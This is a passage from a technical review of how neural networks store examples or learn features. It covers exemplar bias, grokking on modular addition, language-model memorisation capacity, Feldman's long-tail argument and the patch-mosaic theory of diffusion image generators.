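| Cue conflict | Green diamonds (dax), purple circles (fep) | Colour or shape | 50% dax |
| Zero shot | Green diamonds (dax), purple diamonds (fep) | Dax | 77% dax |
| Partial exposure | Green diamonds (dax), purple diamonds and purple circles (fep) | Dax | 61% dax |

The cue-conflict condition measures which property a learner finds easier to use. Dasgupta and colleagues use the other two conditions to measure exemplar bias, which they define as accuracy in the zero-shot condition minus accuracy under partial exposure. The purple circles are further evidence that shape doesn't matter, so they should not affect a learner that follows the rule. They do affect a learner that compares items on all their properties, because the new item shares a shape with them.

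They first checked the measure on points in a plane. Linear classifiers had no exemplar bias, kernel methods with a local measure of similarity had a strong one, and small neural networks fell in between. They then trained a recurrent network to classify film reviews as positive or negative, with the word "film" as the irrelevant property. When no training review contained "film", the network was 84 per cent accurate on reviews containing the word. When "film" appeared only in training reviews with one sentiment, accuracy on "film" reviews with the other sentiment fell to 30 per cent. The exemplar bias, which is the difference between these two accuracies, was 0.54.

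Residual networks trained on photographs of faces had the same bias, even for pairs of properties that were equally easy to learn. Removing data could therefore improve the results. For a network trained to identify photographs labelled "male", accuracy on blond males rose from 60 to 75 per cent when the researchers removed all the other blond people from the training data. A simple correlation between hair colour and label does not explain this, because other mixtures of data with the same correlation did not have the same effect.

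The results are good evidence that ordinary networks often fail to separate a relevant feature from an irrelevant one, but weaker evidence that the networks store examples. Dasgupta and colleagues' measure depends on how many properties influence a decision, so a network with no stored examples would count as exemplar-based if it gave weight to both colour and shape. An exemplar model that compared items only by colour would always answer "dax" and count as rule-based.

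### Information in the weights and in the prompt

A transformer can store labels in its weights during training, or it can get them from labelled examples in the prompt. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, ran the partial-exposure test with each source of labels. Each item was a list of 64 numbers, and the two halves of the list served as the two properties.

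In the first version, every kind of item kept the same label throughout training, so the network had to hold the labels in its weights. It followed the rule completely on the new combination. In the second version, the labels changed from prompt to prompt, so the network had to learn them from 12 labelled items in each prompt. It then chose the label of the item that shared one property with the new combination as often as the label of the item that shared the other, as an exemplar model would.

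The result for prompts fits the way attention averages the items in a prompt by similarity. The result for weights is the opposite of what one would expect if training left a store of examples that the network compares on all their properties. But Dasgupta and colleagues' networks, which also held their information in weights, showed a strong exemplar bias. The difference may arise because Chan and colleagues' items had two cleanly separated halves, whereas a network has to learn to detect hair colour in a photograph.

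Chan and colleagues also gave the prompt version to language models, using words for colours and shapes and nonsense words as labels. A model with 70 billion weights partly followed the rule, one with 7 billion did so less, and one with 1 billion behaved almost exactly like an exemplar model. Making the small transformers trained on artificial data larger did not make them follow the rule more, but training them on prompts that required a rule did. Chan and colleagues suggest that natural language contains many such rules and that only large models pick them up. These models date from 2022, so their sizes are a poor guide to how today's models behave.

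Later work shows that a network may also use the prompt to select a pattern stored in its weights. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) trained transformers on sequences from K random processes, each with its own probabilities for which symbol follows which. A network can identify which of the K processes produced the prompt and predict from the probabilities it has stored for that process. It can also estimate the probabilities from the prompt itself, which works for a new process too. The method used depended on K. At intermediate values, a network could first estimate from the prompt and then rely more on the stored probabilities later in training.

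### Generalising without shared features

Each part of a new combination has at least occurred in training. Critics of neural networks have long argued that a network can't use a part it has never encountered, because training doesn't adjust the weights on an input that is always zero. Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, showed that whether a network has this limitation depends on its architecture.

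The first task was to copy five-digit binary numbers. The training data contained only even numbers, so the last digit was always 0, and the test used only odd numbers. People find this easy. A network with a separate weight for every connection copied only 12 per cent of the odd numbers correctly. A convolutional network copied all of them, because its shared weights applied what it had learned about a 1 in other positions to the last position too.

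In the second task, a network had to tell sequences such as "ga ti ga" (ABA) from sequences such as "li na na" (ABB), and the test used syllables that had not occurred in training. Mitchell and Bowers applied the same detectors to every syllable, as a convolutional network applies the same detectors at every position. Each syllable had three inputs, which recorded whether it occurred in the first, second and third positions. In "wo fe wo", the pattern for "wo" is 1, 0, 1, which occurs only in ABA sequences. This network classified every test sequence correctly, but without this weight sharing it scored 45 per cent, about the same as guessing.

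These networks generalise even when the raw test inputs don't overlap with the training inputs, but they still rely on a kind of similarity. When two positions use the same weight, correcting the output at one also changes the output at the other, so their gradients overlap in Domingos's sense. The experiments show that distance between raw inputs can be a poor guide to which inputs a network will treat as alike. Mitchell and Bowers chose which weights to share with the task in mind, so the experiments don't show that training discovers such symmetries.

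### More data and larger models

A standard network might learn to recombine parts without such help if it had enough size and data. In an early test, *-CFQ* (2020) gave networks questions built from familiar parts and found that more training data kept helping, but new combinations remained difficult at every training set size.

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, give the most favourable answer so far. They built families of artificial tasks from M modules, each a set of weights. Adding up a few modules produces a small network. A second, ordinary network with no built-in modules receives an input and a description of the task, and has to reproduce the small network's outputs.

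The network did better on combinations it had not trained on when it was larger and when it trained on more tasks. In some experiments it generalised well even when the researchers held out at least 99 per cent of the tasks. The number of training tasks it needed also grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. The benefit of size is notable because a larger network can also memorise more. Redhardt and colleagues prove that the number of units needed for a general solution grows only in proportion to the number of modules, M. Doubling the modules from 16 to 32 therefore roughly doubles the size of the general solution, but it multiplies the number of three-module combinations to memorise by almost nine, from 560 to 4,960. The proof does not show that training will find this compact solution.

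Scale helped only if every module occurred in the training tasks and no group of modules occurred only with each other. If red objects are always circles and blue ones always squares, the network can't learn from the data whether a label refers to the colour or the shape. Results were also worse when some modules occurred only rarely. The paper by Redhardt and colleagues was first titled *Scale leads to compositional generalization*, and the later "can lead" describes these findings better.

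Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion with images. They trained a residual network to name two properties of each picture, such as colour and shape. With four times as many pictures of the same combinations, accuracy was still 60 to 80 per cent lower on new combinations than on familiar ones. This particular failure was almost inevitable, because each of the three values of one property occurred with only one value of the other. The two properties were therefore completely confounded, as in the cue-conflict condition, and more pictures of the same combinations could not separate them.

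Their other results don't have this problem. In one test, each property had three values, and each value was paired in training with two of the three values of the other property. Networks were nearly perfect on familiar combinations but much worse on new ones, with accuracy at recognising digits falling by about 78 per cent. They did better when trained on a larger share of the possible combinations, and when each property had more values. Networks trained on less than a tenth of the combinations learned misleading features. With a moderate share, a simple classifier could read both properties from the representation, but accuracy on new combinations only reached 60 to 80 per cent. With more than three quarters, accuracy exceeded 90 per cent on most of the datasets, and each picture's representation was close to the sum of one list of numbers for its first property and another for its second.

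Uselis and colleagues prove that two combinations for each value are enough to classify every other combination if the representation has this additive form and the properties' directions are sufficiently independent. The hard part is therefore learning the representation. Large pretrained image models such as CLIP and DINOv2 had this form only partly. The best of them exceeded 90 per cent on at least one property in every dataset, but none generalised perfectly.

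The two studies give very different figures for the share of combinations a network needs, 1 per cent and three quarters, but the totals also differ. One per cent of a million tasks is 10,000 tasks, in which each module occurs many times with different partners, while three quarters of a grid of ten colours and ten shapes is 75 combinations. *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) suggests that the percentage is the wrong measure. Its simulated robots learned to follow commands consisting of a verb, an adjective and a noun, and always trained on a third of the possible commands. With 180 possible commands they succeeded on 85 per cent of the new ones, but with 48 they succeeded on only 29 per cent. Each verb occurred in about ten training commands in the larger set and about four in the smaller one.

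Practising the parts separately can also help. In *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks*, Ito, Klinger and colleagues (2022) gave people tasks that combined three rules, such as attending to red, checking whether both stimuli matched and pressing a button with a certain finger. People were 88 per cent accurate on four practised combinations and 84 per cent accurate on new ones; guessing would give 25 per cent. They did slightly better on new combinations that were more similar to a practised one, sharing two rules with it rather than one. A simple network scored 23 per cent on the new combinations without prior practice, and only 32 per cent when it was first trained on single rules. As the researchers trained networks on single rules and pairs of rules, the networks represented each rule more consistently across contexts and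 became more accurate on the full tasks.

More varied data can hurt generalisation at first. In *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026), small transformers learned two rules for continuing a sequence. Adding a little data for the second rule could stop a network from generalising on the first, while adding enough could help it generalise on the first even when that rule's own data were too scarce. The test used held-out examples of each rule, not new combinations of the two. But Dasgupta and colleagues' face networks showed the same pattern when tested on a new combination, which became harder to classify when the training data included photographs from one neighbouring group.

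## What makes a network store examples or learn features

Krotov and Hopfield moved an associative memory between features and prototypes by changing the exponent in its matching formula. When a network's design stays fixed, whether it stores examples or learns features depends on the amount of data, the length of training and whether training penalises large weights.

### A toy network that changes with its data

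Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, trained very small networks to compress their inputs and then reconstruct them. Each input is a list of 10,000 numbers, one for each possible feature. A feature has a 99.9 per cent chance of being absent, which gives it the value 0, so a typical input contains about ten features. The network reduces the list x to two numbers, h, and then tries to recover it:

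h = Wx, and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a table of weights, Wᵀ is the same table used in reverse, b is a list of adjustable constants, and ReLU turns negative results into zero. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′. Two numbers can't preserve 10,000 independent features, so the network has to discard most of the information.

Because h consists of two numbers, Henighan and colleagues could plot it as a point. One plot shows where each training example lands, and another shows where each feature would land on its own. With small datasets, the features form no clear pattern, but the examples lie at the corners of a regular polygon. With large datasets, five features form a pentagon and the network largely ignores the other 9,995. Both arrangements are cases of superposition, since two dimensions hold more than two items.

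To store six examples this way, the network can place them at the corners of a hexagon. Suppose the examples share no features and each corner is far enough from the centre that its dot product with itself is 2. Its dot product with each neighbouring corner is then 1, and with the other three corners it is negative. The reverse step reconstructs every stored example in proportion to its dot product with h. The constants in b can subtract the equivalent of 1, which leaves 1 for the correct example and nothing for the others. The network therefore returns each stored example perfectly, but for a new input it can return only mixtures of the six.

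Adding examples brings the corners closer together, so the network needs larger weights to tell them apart. With 30 examples, the dot product of each corner with itself has to be about 46 instead of 2. Training included weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, which discourages such solutions. The examples' distances from the centre peaked when the dataset had about 30 examples, then fell quickly as it grew.

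The networks stored examples when trained on up to about 700 inputs and learned features when trained on about 5,000 or more. In between, neither plot showed a clear pattern, and the error on new inputs was higher than on either side. Researchers call this rise and fall in error double descent. It also occurred in networks that compressed their inputs to more than two numbers. Longer training made the peak higher, and very strong weight decay removed it.

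Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher who replicated the main results, investigated what determines the dataset size at which networks switch from storing examples to learning features. Changing the strength of weight decay made no difference. When Jermyn changed how often features occurred, the networks learned them once each had appeared about ten times in the dataset, as one would expect if a feature has to appear in several combinations before a network can separate it from the features that appear with it. The pattern was less clear in networks with more dimensions.

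Jermyn also repeated some examples. In a dataset of 30,000 inputs, each feature occurs about 30 times. Memorising an input that occurs R times helps to reconstruct about ten features in each copy, or 10R in total. By a rough estimate, this becomes as useful as learning one feature when R is 3. In the experiments, two or three copies had little effect, but an input that appeared five times took the place of one of the five features. When more than five inputs were repeated, they displaced all the features. A network may therefore fail to learn features even from a large dataset if some of the examples are duplicates.

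### Delayed generalisation on modular addition

A network can also change from storing examples to using features while it trains on the same data. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered all of those pairs correctly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

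The network receives the numbers as arbitrary symbols, so nothing in the input indicates that 57 comes between 56 and 58. It can fit the training pairs by memorising an answer for each one, but this doesn't help with new pairs. Nanda and colleagues found that the network later learned a general method based on circles.

The method places each number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency. Adding two numbers then corresponds to adding their angles. The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine and combines them using standard identities, such as

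cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

For every possible answer c, the network calculates the cosine of the difference between the combined angle and the angle for c. The cosine is largest when c is correct.

With a single frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied in most detail used five, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, while the correct answer scores 1. If all five frequencies count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and this wrong answer only 1.4. This is compositional reuse, because the network represents a number with the same five sines and five cosines in every sum.

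Nanda and colleagues confirmed that the finished network depended on this method. Removing any of the five frequencies from its output greatly increased the error, while keeping only those five reduced it by 70 per cent. They could therefore track the two solutions separately during training by testing the network on the training pairs with the five frequencies removed.

| Epochs | Training error | Test error | Training error without the five frequencies |
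|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | Falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Low | High | Rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Falls suddenly | Levels off |

In the second phase, the network shifts from recalling memorised answers to calculating them, but the answers it gives stay the same. Test accuracy improves only in the third phase, when weight decay removes what is left of the memorised solution. A sudden improvement on new inputs can therefore be the end of a gradual change, and a network that still fails on new inputs may already contain useful features.

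### Why weight decay favours the general solution

Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or some similar constraint. Varma, Shah and colleagues proposed a reason in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023). Even when every training answer is correct, a network can reduce its training loss further by giving the correct answers higher scores, which usually takes larger weights. Weight decay shrinks the weights, so training favours the solution that produces high scores with small weights, which Varma and colleagues call more efficient.

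Memorising another example requires more weight, but the trigonometric method can handle it without any extra. Suppose memorisation needs one unit of weight for each training example and the trigonometric method needs 1,000 units in total. Memorisation then needs less weight with 500 examples, and the trigonometric method needs less with 3,800. Varma and colleagues measured this by training some networks on random labels, which they could only memorise, and others on enough data that they relied almost entirely on the trigonometric method. At a given score, the size of the weights increased with the number of examples in the first group but not in the second.

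Efficiency explains why the general solution eventually replaces memorisation, but the delay before test error falls also requires the network to learn the general solution more slowly. In a simplified simulation, Varma and colleagues gave the two solutions equal learning speeds, and test error fell immediately. When they instead made the general solution less efficient, test error never fell.

The theory also predicts that a network can go back to storing examples. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all the pairs, then continued training them on a small part of the same data. When that part was below a critical size, accuracy on the remaining pairs fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The networks had received no new information that could interfere with what they had learned, so this "ungrokking" is strong evidence that the amount of data determined which solution survived. Near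 the critical size, the two solutions can balance. Of 200 networks trained on slightly more data than the critical size, at least six ended with middling test accuracy.

The strength of weight decay had no effect on the critical size for ungrokking, as the theory predicts, because weight decay penalises both solutions. Jermyn treated a similar result in the toy networks as evidence that pressure on the weights did not set the threshold. Varma and colleagues' theory weakens that inference, since weight decay can cause the change even if its strength doesn't affect where the change occurs.

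The main gap in the theory is that other researchers have observed grokking without weight decay. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself has a similar but weaker preference for efficient solutions. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) lists other explanations, including one in which the network starts with lazy training, when its kernel is almost fixed, and learns features only later. The paper itself describes weight decay as a threshold that determines whether the periodic structure forms. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also finds that weight decay removes the frequencies outside the final solution.

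A network doesn't always have to memorise before it generalises. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers of many sizes on modular division and compared how long each took to generalise with how long a network of the same size took to memorise an equal amount of random data. Memorising took about 37 epochs when the data filled a tenth of the network's estimated capacity, but about 3,100 when it filled half. Larger networks therefore memorised the same data much faster, while their time to generalise fell less steeply.

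Small networks generalised without delay, even when they had more than enough capacity to memorise the data. Consistent delays began at roughly the size where memorising became faster than generalising. Song and Ye's formulas also predicted that no size of network would show a delay every time above a modulus of about 168, and Song and Ye found none that did at 197 or 199. Whether a network memorises first therefore depends partly on which solution it can learn sooner.

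### How much a language model can memorise

Networks can also run out of capacity to store examples. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured the capacity of language models in *How much do language models memorize?* by training transformers on random sequences of 64 tokens. Each token came from a vocabulary of 2,048 and so carried 11 bits, which made 704 bits per sequence. The sequences had no pattern to learn, so a model could predict the tokens only by memorising them. The number of bits it had memorised from a sequence was 704 minus the number needed to encode that sequence using the model's predictions.

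As the dataset grew, the total information stored stopped increasing at about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 6.86 million weights stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to 36,000 complete sequences. Doubling the precision of each weight from 16 to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so the practical limit on storage is much lower than the number of bits in the weights.

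Ordinary text contains patterns as well as details, so a model may predict a passage correctly without having memorised it. Morris and colleagues give the example of a question asking for 2¹⁰⁰, which a model might answer by calculation. They therefore counted as memorised only the information about a text that a reference model trained on much more data did not provide. Models trained on small datasets memorised the individual texts. Once the data exceeded a model's capacity, the model retained less about each text and began to improve on new ones. Test error peaked around this change, as it did in the toy networks.

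Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without room to store each text separately has to share information between texts, which leads to generalisation. They also tested whether models could complete a 64-token passage from its first 32 tokens. Models trained on very small datasets completed every training passage, but those trained on large datasets completed training passages no more often than passages they had never seen. Reproducing a passage word for word is therefore not enough to show that a model has stored it.

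A large language model's weights have too few bits to preserve all of its training text, and their measured capacity is much lower than their number of bits. At 3.6 bits per weight, a model that Morris and colleagues mention, with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, could hold only about one bit for every 520 tokens. This is an average, so the model could still store some passages in full. Results from the toy networks suggest that repeated passages are the most likely to be stored this way. Morris and colleagues removed duplicates from their data, so their results on ordinary text don't measure the effect of repetition.

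Morris and colleagues also call the change they observed grokking, but it occurred as the dataset grew, not during long training on fixed data. Nanda and colleagues' network switched to a general solution while it still had spare capacity. It had roughly 225,000 weights, and the answers to its training pairs amounted to about 26,000 bits. Even at the 0.785 bits per weight that Song and Ye measured in their own transformers, it could have stored nearly seven times as much. Networks may therefore learn features even when they have spare capacity, although a shortage can push them towards doing so.

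### Grammar in larger networks

Grokking is harder to look for in language models because they train on each text about once, as *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) points out. They have no long period in which they already fit the training data but don't yet generalise to new inputs. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, 2026) looked for something similar in models with 35, 60 and 130 million weights, trained on about 200 million tokens of web text.

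Muckatira and colleagues tested models on pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. For each pair, they identified the phrase containing both the difference and the context needed to judge it, then checked whether either version of the phrase appeared word for word in the training text. For five types of grammar, the models generally reached 80 per cent accuracy on pairs with familiar phrases before the rest. The improvement on unfamiliar phrases also came with changes inside the models, including attention, concentrated in a few places, from the critical word to the relevant context.

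The delay is consistent with models learning particular phrases before the general rule. But phrases that occur in the training text probably also contain more common words, which could itself make them easier. Splitting the sentence pairs at random did not usually produce such a long delay, but this doesn't rule out an effect of word frequency. Muckatira and colleagues also selected types of grammar in which they could measure a transition, and left out the one eligible type that showed no delay. The largest of these models is far smaller than a leading language model, so the results are weak evidence of how common this pattern is at that scale.

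### Why a good learner may need to memorise

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that accurate learning can require memorisation, because many real datasets contain a long tail of rare cases. Photographs of birds, for example, include many species seen from different angles and in different surroundings. Some of these combinations may appear only once in the training data, and the network may be unable to work out their labels from the others. Removing memorisation could therefore make the network less accurate, which would not happen if memorisation were only a stage before generalisation.

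Suppose a network trains on 1,000 photographs. There are 100 uncommon groups, each making up one in 1,000 of all photographs, and 10,000 very rare groups, each making up one in 100,000. The remaining 80 per cent belong to common groups. About 37 of the uncommon groups and 99 of the very rare ones will appear exactly once in the training data. Memorising the labels of the 37 uncommon examples helps with 3.7 per cent of future photographs, while memorising those of the 99 very rare ones helps with only 0.1 per cent.

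The training data doesn't show which examples belong to which kind of group, because each group appears only once. The network has to memorise all 136 labels to benefit from the 37 useful ones, although the other 99 are almost useless. The same reasoning can apply to mislabelled examples. If an unusual photograph's label is more likely to be right than wrong, the best strategy is to memorise the label.

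Feldman proved that each such example a learner fails to fit adds, on average, at least τ₁ to its error rate:

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here n is the number of training examples, α is the frequency of a group, and E is the average over all groups. The formula gives the expected frequency of a group that has appeared exactly once. In the example above, it is about 0.28/n. Feldman also calculated it for 50,000 examples from 50,000 groups whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, in which the second most common group is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. Each unfitted example then adds about 0.47/n to the expected error. About 17 per cent of the training examples are the only ones from their groups. With ten equally common labels, a learner that fits none of these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible.

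Feldman's argument assumes that the labels of rare groups are hard to predict from other groups. This is true of the coloured objects when each has an arbitrary name, but not when each price is the sum of a value for colour and a value for shape. The argument therefore supports storing examples only for the part of a task that learned features can't predict. It also requires a measure of similarity, because memorising one photograph of a bird is useful only if the network treats other photographs from the same group as similar.

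### What happens when memorised examples are removed

Testing this argument requires identifying memorised examples. Feldman defined a training example's memorisation score as the probability that a network labels it correctly after training on it, minus the probability that it does so after training without it. If these probabilities are 95 per cent and 20 per cent, the score is 0.75. An easy example has a score near zero, because the network can infer its label from the other examples.

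Calculating this directly would require retraining the network many times for every example. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70 per cent of the data. For any example, they could then compare the networks trained on it with the rest. They used the same comparison to measure how much each training image affected accuracy on each test image.

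On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, about 32 per cent of the training images had memorisation scores of at least 0.3. Removing these images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6, so the memorised images were slightly more useful than average. The high-scoring images were a mixture of unusual, ambiguous and mislabelled ones, as Feldman's theory predicts.

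Feldman and Zhang found more specific evidence in pairs where one memorised training image had a large effect on accuracy on one test image. They counted a pair if both images had the same label and training on the first raised accuracy on the second by at least 15 percentage points.

| Dataset | Pairs | Test images affected | Share of all test images | Affected by only one training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
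| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

Feldman and Zhang removed the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs, which made up at most 2 per cent of the training set. Overall test accuracy fell from 76.1 to 73.5 per cent, while accuracy on the 888 test images in the pairs fell from 72.1 to 45.4 per cent. The errors added on those 888 images accounted for almost all of the overall loss, so the removed images were useful mainly for recognising a few specific test images.

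This is close to what the stored-example account predicts. Most of the pairs also looked alike, which suggests that the network used the memorised image to recognise a similar one. But the strongest effects, above 40 percentage points, almost always involved near-duplicates or photographs taken together. CIFAR-100 contains many such images, so the results exaggerate how much memorisation helps with genuinely new inputs. More than 80 per cent of the effects were below 40 points, and most of those pairs did not come from the same set of photographs.

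Feldman and Zhang also looked for where in the network memorisation occurs. They trained a network on all of CIFAR-100, then kept its representation and retrained only the last layer on random parts of the data. Just 38 training images then had memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The earlier layers had already represented most of the unusual images similarly to other images in their class. In this network, memorisation was therefore part of learning the representation rather than a separate list of exceptions in the last layer.

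*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on language tasks. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) counts the results as support, but warns that it is unclear how far proofs that memorisation is necessary apply to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples can also help a network handle new combinations. For instance, a network might have to memorise the name of a rare shape from a single example, but could then recognise that shape in a different colour if it represents shape and colour separately.

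## Image generators that recombine parts of training images

A network that stores whole images can only reproduce them, but one that stores small pieces can combine those pieces into new images. Both accounts could be right about such a network. Researchers have studied this possibility most closely in diffusion models, which many image generators use.

### From noise to an image

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, a program takes a training image x and adds random noise z of strength σ to its pixels, which gives y = x + σz. The network receives y and tries to recover x, and training penalises the squared error. The noise ranges from slight to so strong that almost nothing of the image remains. (Most versions also dim the image as they add noise, but the argument is the same.)

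To generate an image, the program starts with pure noise. The network estimates the clean image, and the program moves the noisy image a small step towards that estimate. The network then makes a new estimate from the slightly cleaner image, and after many such steps the noise has become a picture.

A noisy input could have come from many different images. The estimate with the lowest squared error is the average of those images, weighted by how probable each one is. If the only possible originals are the training images x₁, x₂ and so on, the perfect estimate is

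x̂(y) = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖y − xⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

The weights have much the same form as in the exemplar model, and the output is an average of the stored items themselves, as in Ramsauer and colleagues' associative memory.

Suppose a model has two training images of 64 pixels, one all black (−1) and one all white (1), and the pixels of a noisy image average 0.1. The white image gets 53 per cent of the weight in the estimate of the clean image at a noise strength of 10, 81 per cent at 3, and more than 99.999 per cent at 1. Each step towards white also makes the next estimate whiter. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, describe this feedback and explain why it always ends at a single training image. A network that solved its training task perfectly could therefore only reproduce its training data, and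 real diffusion models produce new images because they fall short of that solution.

### Matching patches instead of whole images

Kamb and Ganguli trace this shortfall to two restrictions on convolutional networks. Each output pixel depends only on a limited area around it, and the network applies the same detectors at every position. Kamb and Ganguli derived the best possible denoiser under each restriction from the training images, without training a network.

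| Restriction | What the denoiser compares | What it can generate |
|---|---|---|
| None | The whole image with whole training images | Training images |
| Same treatment of every position | The whole image with training images shifted to any position | Shifted training images |
| Local views | Each patch with training patches from the same position | New combinations, with each part in its usual place |
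| Both | Each patch with training patches from any position | New combinations, with parts in any place |

With local views, the denoiser applies the formula to each pixel separately. It compares the patch around the pixel with every training patch and averages the central pixels of those patches, weighted by similarity. Distant pixels can therefore match patches from different training images. Comparing patches at every position also solves the registration problem for these patches, because they are small and rigid.

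Kamb and Ganguli proved that if the image-generation process converges, it produces what they call a locally consistent patch mosaic. Every pixel in the finished image equals the central pixel of the training patch that most resembles the area around that pixel.

The simplest example uses the same black and white training images and compares patches of 3 × 3 pixels, so every training patch is either all black or all white. A finished image is consistent if every pixel matches the colour of most of the nine pixels in its patch. A stripe two pixels wide passes this test because each of its pixels has at least six pixels of its own colour in its patch, while a stripe one pixel wide fails because each has only three.

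On a grid of 8 × 8 pixels whose opposite edges join, 46 patterns of vertical stripes are consistent, including the two plain images. Horizontal stripes add 44 more, for a total of 90. A 4 × 4 square without its four corners is also consistent, and it can occur in 64 positions and two colours, which adds 128 images. Two training images therefore permit at least 218 finished images. For a 32 × 32 grid, stripes alone give about 9.7 million. The rule allows all of these images, but random noise need not lead to them equally often.

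### Predicting individual images

Kamb and Ganguli tested the theory by giving their patch denoiser and a trained network the same starting noise. They first estimated the patch size for each stage of generation from the trained network. The patches started large and shrank to 3 × 3 pixels by the end, so generation settled the broad layout before the details.

The table gives the median agreement over 100 images, measured by r², which is 1 for a perfect match. It also shows how well the perfect denoiser, which reproduces whole training images, predicted the same outputs.

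| Training images | Residual network, patches | Residual network, whole images | U-Net, patches | U-Net, whole images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Clothing | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Small photographs | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| Faces | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

The patch theory scores higher in every case, but the second figure for each network shows how much agreement a theory can reach easily. Pictures of clothing are so alike that even the whole-image theory scores 0.80 for one network, which makes the small photographs the stronger test.

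The theory also reproduces the networks' mistakes. Networks trained on pictures of clothing sometimes drew trousers with three legs or tops with three arms, and the patch denoiser made these errors too when it started from the same noise. Kamb and Ganguli attribute this to the small size of the patches late in generation, when they are less than about five pixels wide. One part of the image can then develop into a leg without information about how many legs there are elsewhere.

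The theory fits some other networks less well. For the U-Net trained on faces, agreement was higher when the denoiser compared patches only with training patches from the same position (0.90 against 0.85). This network can receive information from the whole image, including its borders, so its output at each pixel can depend on the pixel's position. Eyes and mouths also occur in similar places in most of the photographs. When Kamb and Ganguli removed the borders of the digit images by joining opposite edges, agreement for the residual network fell to 0.77.

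Attention layers break the assumption of local views because they can combine information from any part of an image. For a U-Net with attention, trained on the small photographs, agreement with the patch mosaic was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for whole images. The most common kind of output resembled the patch mosaic but contained a more coherent object, often against a smoother background. The theory doesn't explain how attention produces these differences.

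Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026), in *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, tested patch matching on U-Nets with attention and on diffusion transformers, which use attention throughout. Patch matching predicted these networks' images with a median r² of about 0.85 to 0.93. Agreement was highest after 10 to 30 passes through the training data and then slowly declined, so patch matching may describe an early stage of learning in such networks better than the finished result.

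### Why the patches have to shrink

Hunt and colleagues also worked out when patch matching becomes memorisation. Identifying one image among 50,000 takes about 15.6 bits of information (log₂ 50,000). If a noisy patch provides more than this, it usually identifies the training image it came from, and the denoiser copies that image. If the patch provides less, many training images remain plausible and the denoiser averages over them.

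In one example, patches of 15 × 15 pixels restored a noisy training image perfectly but did badly on a new image. Patches of 5 × 5 did badly on both because they left out useful context. The best width was seven pixels, close to the limit the theory predicts.

When the noise is strong, the information each pixel provides is proportional to 1/σ², so halving the noise makes each pixel four times as informative. The patch must then have a quarter as many pixels to stay below the limit, so its width must halve. This is why patches shrink during generation. The allowed patch size grows slowly with the number of training images, because doubling the dataset raises the limit by one bit.

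### Networks trained on different images

If a network builds its images from stored examples, networks with different examples might be expected to produce different images. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*. They trained pairs of U-Nets, each network on a separate set of faces, and gave both networks in a pair the same noise.

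With up to 100 training images, each network reproduced images from its own set. With 1,000, the results resembled particular training images but were distorted. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly identical faces that did not resemble any image in either set, and their error was the same on new images as on training images. Kadkhodaie and colleagues concluded that the networks had learned almost the same function, which no longer depended on the particular images in their training sets.

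They describe this function in terms of features. Around any given input, the network's output has the form

f(y) = Σₖ λₖ (eₖ · y) eₖ

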